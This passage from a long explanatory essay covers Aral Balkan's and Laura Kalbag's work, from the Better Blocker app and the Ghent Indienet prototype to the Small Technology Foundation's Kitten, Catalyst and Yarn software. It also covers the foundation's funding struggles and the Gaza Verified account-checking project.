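| Requests | 358,099 | 262,960 | 27% |
| Data | 6.22 GB | 5.5 GB | 12% |
| Time | 1.1 days | 22.68 hours | 14% |

That comes to about 19 fewer requests and a little under three seconds saved per site. The figures are approximate and come from Better's own testing tool. The page also advertised the 27% as "27% Safer", which the test could not establish. The test counted the requests that Better blocked, but not the trackers Better missed or how much information each one could collect.

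Charging about £5 for Better also limited how many people it could protect. By the end of August 2018 it had sold about 17,200 copies and brought in about $60,700, according to Balkan's *Better Blocker*. That averages around $2,250 a month, before server costs of roughly €250. The income helped pay the rent but could not pay for a full-time developer. Balkan wanted millions of users and considered making the app free and asking for subscriptions, but he worried about losing the sales income and paying more for servers.

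Better also left Balkan and Kalbag dependent on Apple, which Balkan had treated as an exception in 2014. After moving to Ireland, they could not afford to run organisations in two countries, so they needed to transfer Better from Ind.ie's developer account to the Small Technology Foundation's. Balkan (2020) explained in *Dear Apple, a little help here?* that Better used Apple's iCloud service, and Apple did not let developers transfer apps that used iCloud between accounts. He asked Apple to change the name and address on the old account instead, but Apple refused.

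The alternative was to withdraw Better and publish it again as a new app. In *"Apple Says 'No!'" and what that means for the future of Better Blocker*, Balkan (2020) wrote that Better would lose four years of reviews and its place on Apple's page of recommended Safari extensions, which brought in an unknown share of its sales. Existing customers would still get new blocking rules, but would have to buy the app again to get app updates. He made the old version free so that nobody would pay for something he could no longer update.

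Apple then reversed its decision, which made the relaunch unnecessary. *A happy ending to the Better Blocker saga* (Balkan, 2020) lists the losses as a month of development work, more than a week of sales and $99 for a developer account that was no longer needed. Balkan's public appeals had also brought in about €1,400 in donations and raised monthly support from €320 to €508, so the foundation probably gained more money than it lost.

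The foundation retired Better less than two years later, on 15 December 2021, and recommended a rival, 1Blocker, whose developer offered to donate 30% of the revenue from customers who switched. In *Winter catchup*, Kalbag blamed years of App Store bureaucracy and Apple's "latest proposals for privacy violation", presumably its plan that year to scan photos on people's phones for images of child abuse. She added that she would be better off not having to examine some of the worst of the web every month.

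### The Ghent project

While Better was on sale, Balkan returned to the idea of a network. In 2017 he and Kalbag began working with the Belgian city of Ghent on a project, again called Indienet, that explored how a city could give every citizen a website at an address the citizen owned and controlled. They worked with Karl-Filip Coenegrachts and Martine Delannoy. Balkan later introduced Delannoy as the city's Chief Foresight Officer, though by then she had moved to an organisation called Cities of People.

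The project produced a prototype. Small Technology Foundation's *Hallo.gent*, an archived code project, describes a site where a guide called Hallobot led people through registering and setting up their own federated websites, which could communicate with one another. The city never offered the service to all its citizens. In April 2024 Balkan wrote on Mastodon that everyone had loved the prototype, but that the project lost its budget when a conservative local government was elected.

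"Conservative" is a doubtful description of that government. VRT NWS, the Flemish public broadcaster's news service, reported that the winner, the liberal Mathias De Clercq, hoped to form a "broad, progressive administration". De Clercq's party was already governing with the socialists and greens, so the change of power was smaller than Balkan suggests. Balkan may still be right that the project lost its funding because of the election.

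Balkan's complaint implies that the city had set aside a budget, but he didn't say how large it was or how much Ghent had paid. Any payment was probably small compared with what he and Kalbag spent themselves. In the Small Technology Foundation's *Small is Beautiful #5* (2021), a video discussion with Coenegrachts and Delannoy, Balkan said that selling three family homes had basically funded the work. He also called the Ghent project the precursor of the Small Web.

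## What is he building at the Small Technology Foundation?

Balkan is building three pieces of software for the Small Web. Kitten runs a website that belongs to one person, Catalyst lets a host set up such sites for other people, and Yarn is a social app for these sites. Until June 2025 he called Catalyst "Domain" and Yarn "Place". Developers can install Kitten today. Balkan planned to open the first host in 2026, but there is no sign yet that he has. People without technical skills still cannot get a site the way he intends.

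### From Ind.ie to the foundation

Balkan and Kalbag closed Ind.ie because they had moved to Ireland, and carried on the same work under a new name. In August 2019, Balkan announced in *Introducing Small Technology Foundation, Site.js, and Tincan* that they were shutting down the British organisation and had set up an Irish one. He also cancelled Ind.ie's monthly donations, so its supporters had to sign up again. Kalbag explained in *A belated introduction to Small Technology Foundation* that Irish restrictions had prevented them from keeping the old name. She did not miss it, partly because some screen readers pronounced it "Industrial-dot-IE".

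The foundation is a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. Because the foundation has no shares, it cannot accept venture capital and nobody can buy it. This structure gives Balkan's idea of a "stayup" a legal form. The foundation's *Fund Us* invites investors to propose other arrangements, such as a share of revenue.

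The two founders are the whole staff. In 2019 Kalbag wrote that they did most of their work together, though she spent much of her own time on administration. She had long preferred to call herself a designer because "co-founder" made her think of start-up hustlers, but she accepted the title since it fitted the variety of her work. She puts the royalties from her book, *Accessibility for Everyone*, into the foundation. Since 2021 she has taken paid contracts elsewhere while Balkan writes the software.

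### Site.js and Tincan

Balkan launched the foundation at the same time as Site.js, a web server he had spent six months writing. To publish a secure website, people normally have to set up server software and obtain a certificate, a small file that lets browsers make an encrypted connection. Site.js reduced this to three commands. The first installed the program, the second created a page containing "Hello, world", and the third, `site enable`, put the page online and handled the certificate. Site.js could also run small programs, such as a visitor counter a few lines long. People still needed their own server and some confidence with typed commands, so in practice Site.js was a tool for developers.

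Tincan was meant to connect these sites. People's devices would exchange data directly, and each person would also have a server that stayed online when their devices were off. The server would link the network to the ordinary web but would not be able to read private data. Balkan called Tincan the latest version of the idea behind Heartbeat and the Ghent project, and planned to build it with Dat, a family of peer-to-peer tools for sharing data.

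He gave up Site.js because he had learned enough from it to want a different design. In a 2025 post, he called it "an evolutionary dead-end". He had also experimented with *replicated data types*, which let several devices change their own copies of the same data and merge the results later. He concluded that a decentralised web didn't need them, but did need to be easy to use and to connect its members as equals. He had started writing Kitten from scratch in 2022, though he reused Site.js's certificate software and its database, JSDB. Kitten is simpler than Tincan would have been, but a Kitten app keeps its database on the server, so private data is only safe there if the owner's browser encrypts it first.

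In early 2025 Balkan warned the remaining users of Site.js that he would retire it at the end of April and that automatic certificate renewals would start to fail in May. He recommended rewriting their sites in Kitten, as he was doing with the foundation's own.

The Small Technology Foundation's *Research & Development* lists Kitten, Domain and Place as its projects. Tincan is no longer one of them, and Place, now called Yarn, has taken over Tincan's purpose.

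### Kitten, Catalyst and Yarn

Kitten is both a web server and a kit for making websites. A developer writes a page as a file, and Kitten serves it at the matching address. The example on Kitten's home page, a counter that remembers its value after a restart, takes about two dozen lines of code. The biggest difference between Kitten and other web kits is that Kitten has no built-in user accounts. Only the site's owner can sign in, and a developer makes a page private by adding a padlock emoji to its file name. Developers can build accounts for visitors themselves, but Kitten's *Reference* discourages it.

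Sites built with Kitten also update themselves, which matters if their owners are not going to maintain a server. When Balkan fixed a flaw in JSDB that could have let someone else's data run as code, he told developers that their live sites would receive the fix within hours. These updates also give the foundation some central power, because whoever controls Kitten's releases can change the code on every site that accepts them automatically.

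Kitten is the only one of the three to reach a first stable version. In June 2024 Balkan described both Kitten and Domain as "nearing 1.0". Kitten's release of 21 October 2026 still belonged to API version 0, and version 1 came later. Developers can use the API version to see which features they can rely on, and a live site stays on the version its developer chose. Balkan has also used Kitten to finish at least one small app, Look Over There!, which forwards visitors from old web addresses to new ones.

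Catalyst is further along than Yarn. In August 2023 Aral reported that it could install any Kitten app from the web address of its code. But he has moved the launch of the first host, small-web.org, from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026. In February 2026 he was still writing the part of Catalyst that keeps a supply of servers ready. He had not begun Yarn by June 2024 but started it later that year, and Kitten's documentation describes Yarn's functions for profiles and for following people as still in progress.

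The most recent delay came from a change in how people will find one another's sites. In *Web Numbers*, Balkan (2025) objected that domain names cost money and take at least several minutes to buy and set up. His first solution was to give everyone an address under small-web.org. He persuaded the maintainers of the Public Suffix List to add small-web.org so that browsers would treat each person's site as separately owned.

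In January 2025, the free certificate service Let's Encrypt announced that it would issue certificates for IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Balkan then decided that each site would start with only an IP address, such as 135.181.44.50, which he calls a "Web Number". People would save it in an address book next to a name, as they do with phone numbers, and could add a domain name later.

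The comparison with phone numbers has a weakness, because people can usually keep their number when they change phone company, but an IP address normally belongs to the hosting provider. Balkan writes that owners can easily move their site to another host or to a small computer at home. But the move would leave their friends' address books out of date. The software could use the owner's cryptographic key, which would stay the same, to prove that the new address belongs to the same person. The post does not describe such a feature, and without one, people who expect to move would still need a domain name.

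### How someone would get a site

Suppose that Jane, who has no technical training, wants a site on the Small Web. She would go through these steps:

1. Jane signs up with a host such as small-web.org and pays a monthly fee, or enters a code from an organisation that pays for her, such as her city. In 2023 Balkan gave €10 a month as an example. He connected Catalyst to a payment company that year, but public sign-up is still planned.
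2. Catalyst gives her a *virtual private server*, a share of a machine in a data centre that behaves like a separate computer. It keeps some of these ready, and Balkan reports that setting up a site already takes about ten seconds. In 2024 Balkan intended to rent them from the hosting company Hetzner, because he could find no other affordable one that created servers as quickly.
3. Jane's browser creates a secret key and shows it to her as a row of emoji, which she saves in her password manager. The browser sends only a matching public key to the host and to her new server. Kitten's code for this works today.
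4. Catalyst installs Kitten and an app. According to Catalyst's own description, the app is Yarn unless she chooses another, and she can even install Catalyst and become a host herself. Installing apps works, but Yarn is unfinished.
5. To sign in, Jane uses her secret key in her browser to sign a short piece of data, and the server checks the signature against her public key. This works today, and the server never needs a password.
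6. Jane follows a friend's site and exchanges private messages with the friend. Kitten has the encryption functions, and Balkan published a working chat example in 2023. Yarn is meant to turn them into an app for everyday use.

The secret key is 32 bytes long. Balkan chose 256 emoji, one for each possible value of a byte, so the key is a string of 32 emoji. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to guess.

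The encryption lets Jane and her friend agree on a shared key without sending it. Jane has a secret number *a*, and her friend has a secret number *b*. Each browser multiplies its secret by the same public starting point *G* on a mathematical curve, which gives the public keys *aG* and *bG*. Jane's browser fetches *bG* from her friend's site and computes *a*(*bG*). Her friend's browser fetches *aG* and computes *b*(*aG*). Both browsers get *abG* and use it to derive the key that encrypts and decrypts the messages. Someone who sees only *aG* and *bG* has no practical way to work out *abG*.

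The host therefore knows Jane's public key, her server's address and whatever she publishes, and probably also when her server is busy and which other servers it contacts. It cannot read her encrypted messages from the data on the server. But Kitten does not automatically encrypt everything in an app's database. Anything an app stores unencrypted is in ordinary files, which someone who controls the machine could read.

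Jane's browser handles her secret key with code that a server sends it, so a dishonest host, or anyone else who tampered with that code, could make it copy the key. Kitten has no way to check the code yet, though Balkan hopes to add one, perhaps as a browser extension. The design protects Jane from a curious host that leaves the software alone, but it cannot guarantee the foundation's "zero knowledge" principle if the host changes the software. Kitten's documentation acknowledges this and advises activists and others whom a state might target not to use the system. It suggests that people who do not want to trust a host run Kitten and Catalyst on their own hardware.

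Jane will also have no way, at first, to replace her secret key if someone steals it. End-to-end encryption fails in Safari because a bug in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, stops the browser from reading back one of the stored keys. Nearly all browsers on the iPhone use WebKit, so private messaging would currently fail on most iPhones. Balkan has found no acceptable workaround and is waiting for a fix.

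### How the foundation pays for the work

Donations pay for little more than the foundation's web hosting. On 21 June 2024 the foundation had 44 patrons, who together gave €397 a month, about €9 each. That was down from the €508 reached during the 2020 dispute with Apple over Better and the €457 Balkan mentioned in November 2023.

The founders have paid for most of the rest. Balkan wrote in 2019 that after the three home sales his family had no more to sell. In a 2024 post he mentions only two sales, both in Turkey, and he does not explain the difference. Kalbag's contracts have supported the pair since 2021, first with Stately, a software company, and from 2024 with Penpot, which makes an open-source design tool. Balkan wrote in 2024 that he basically worked for free.

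The Small Technology Foundation has applied twice to NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes European Union money to open internet projects. In 2022 NLnet rejected an application for Domain after a round of questions, and Balkan said he was done writing grant proposals. He changed his mind two years later. The second application asked for €50,000, the most the programme allowed, to pay Balkan to work on the Small Web (Small Technology Foundation, 2024). NLnet rejected that too. The Small Technology Foundation's timeline records both rejections but doesn't give NLnet's reasons.

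The 2024 application had an obvious weakness. Balkan wrote that he had spent fifteen minutes submitting it, and when asked what the budget was for, he answered that it would pay him a salary. He did not divide the work into stages or estimate their costs. This was partly on principle, because he thinks such grants favour specific features in existing projects. He wants public money to give developers the freedom that venture capital gives start-ups, without the eventual sale. He called this "commons capital". But NLnet was offering project grants, and the application would have given an assessor little basis for judging what €50,000 would produce.

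The foundation now plans to fund itself through hosting fees. It would charge customers of small-web.org slightly more than it pays for their servers. Balkan still hopes for public funding, but he wrote in 2025 that losing the budget in Ghent had taught him not to make the Small Web depend on such funding.

The plan needs far more customers than the foundation has patrons. If a site cost €10 a month and the foundation kept half, which is probably generous, it would need more than 800 paying sites to earn in a year the €50,000 Balkan asked NLnet for. The foundation also says it does not want to grow. It wants many small hosts around the world to run Catalyst, and they would compete for the same customers. Hosting could support two people on modest pay, but it will bring in no income before a launch.

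### Gaza Verified

Balkan also runs Gaza Verified with a collaborator named Joy. The project checks that Mastodon accounts belonging to people in Gaza are genuine. Many of these people use the fediverse to raise money for food, tents and transport. In its mission statement, Gaza Verified (2026) describes Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide and says that other platforms keep closing Palestinians' accounts. It says the checks are needed because scammers set up fake accounts to collect donations, and other people cite the fakes to argue for banning all Palestinian accounts. Fediverse Report, a newsletter about the network, notes that moderators find it hard to tell real fundraisers from fraudulent ones.

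Joy and Balkan hold a video call with each applicant on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Manganiello (2025), who helps with the project, calls this the most important part of the process. He and Balkan may also check whether an applicant's internet address belongs to a Palestinian network, and he looks closely at the photos and videos the person posts. They keep some of their methods private because scammers could learn from them.

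Mastodon's link verification then makes the result visible. A person adds a link to the Gaza Verified site to their profile, and the site links back. Mastodon checks for the link back and, if it finds one, marks the person's link as verified. An impostor can copy the link but cannot make Gaza Verified link back. The mark shows only that the site recognises the account, so its value depends on how carefully Joy and Balkan conduct the calls. Many people found it difficult to add the link by hand, and Gaza Verified announced a simpler process in which they sign in with their Mastodon account.

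Manganiello also maintains a permanent archive of the verified accounts' posts. Manganiello (2025), in *gaza-archive*, publishes the code for it.

On 20 September 2025 Balkan (2025) launched an emergency appeal for $15,000 to help eight families leave northern Gaza for relative safety in the south, and gave the first $1,000 himself. He later raised the goal to $35,000. His report for the fifth day, posted for Gaza Verified, listed $34,233 in donations and $32,370.42 in payments to 16 families. At that day's exchange rate, the appeal had raised about as much in five days as the foundation's patrons would give in six years at the 2024 rate. Balkan published daily accounts, including the small sums he and Joy had lent the appeal while they waited for donations to clear.

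Gaza Verified appears to be a personal project that the foundation supports. Joy and Balkan vouch for the accounts in their own names, and the foundation does not list the project as part of its work on the Small Web. But the foundation collected the appeal's donations, passed them on, minus card fees, to the families' fundraisers, and suspended its own fundraising while the appeal ran.
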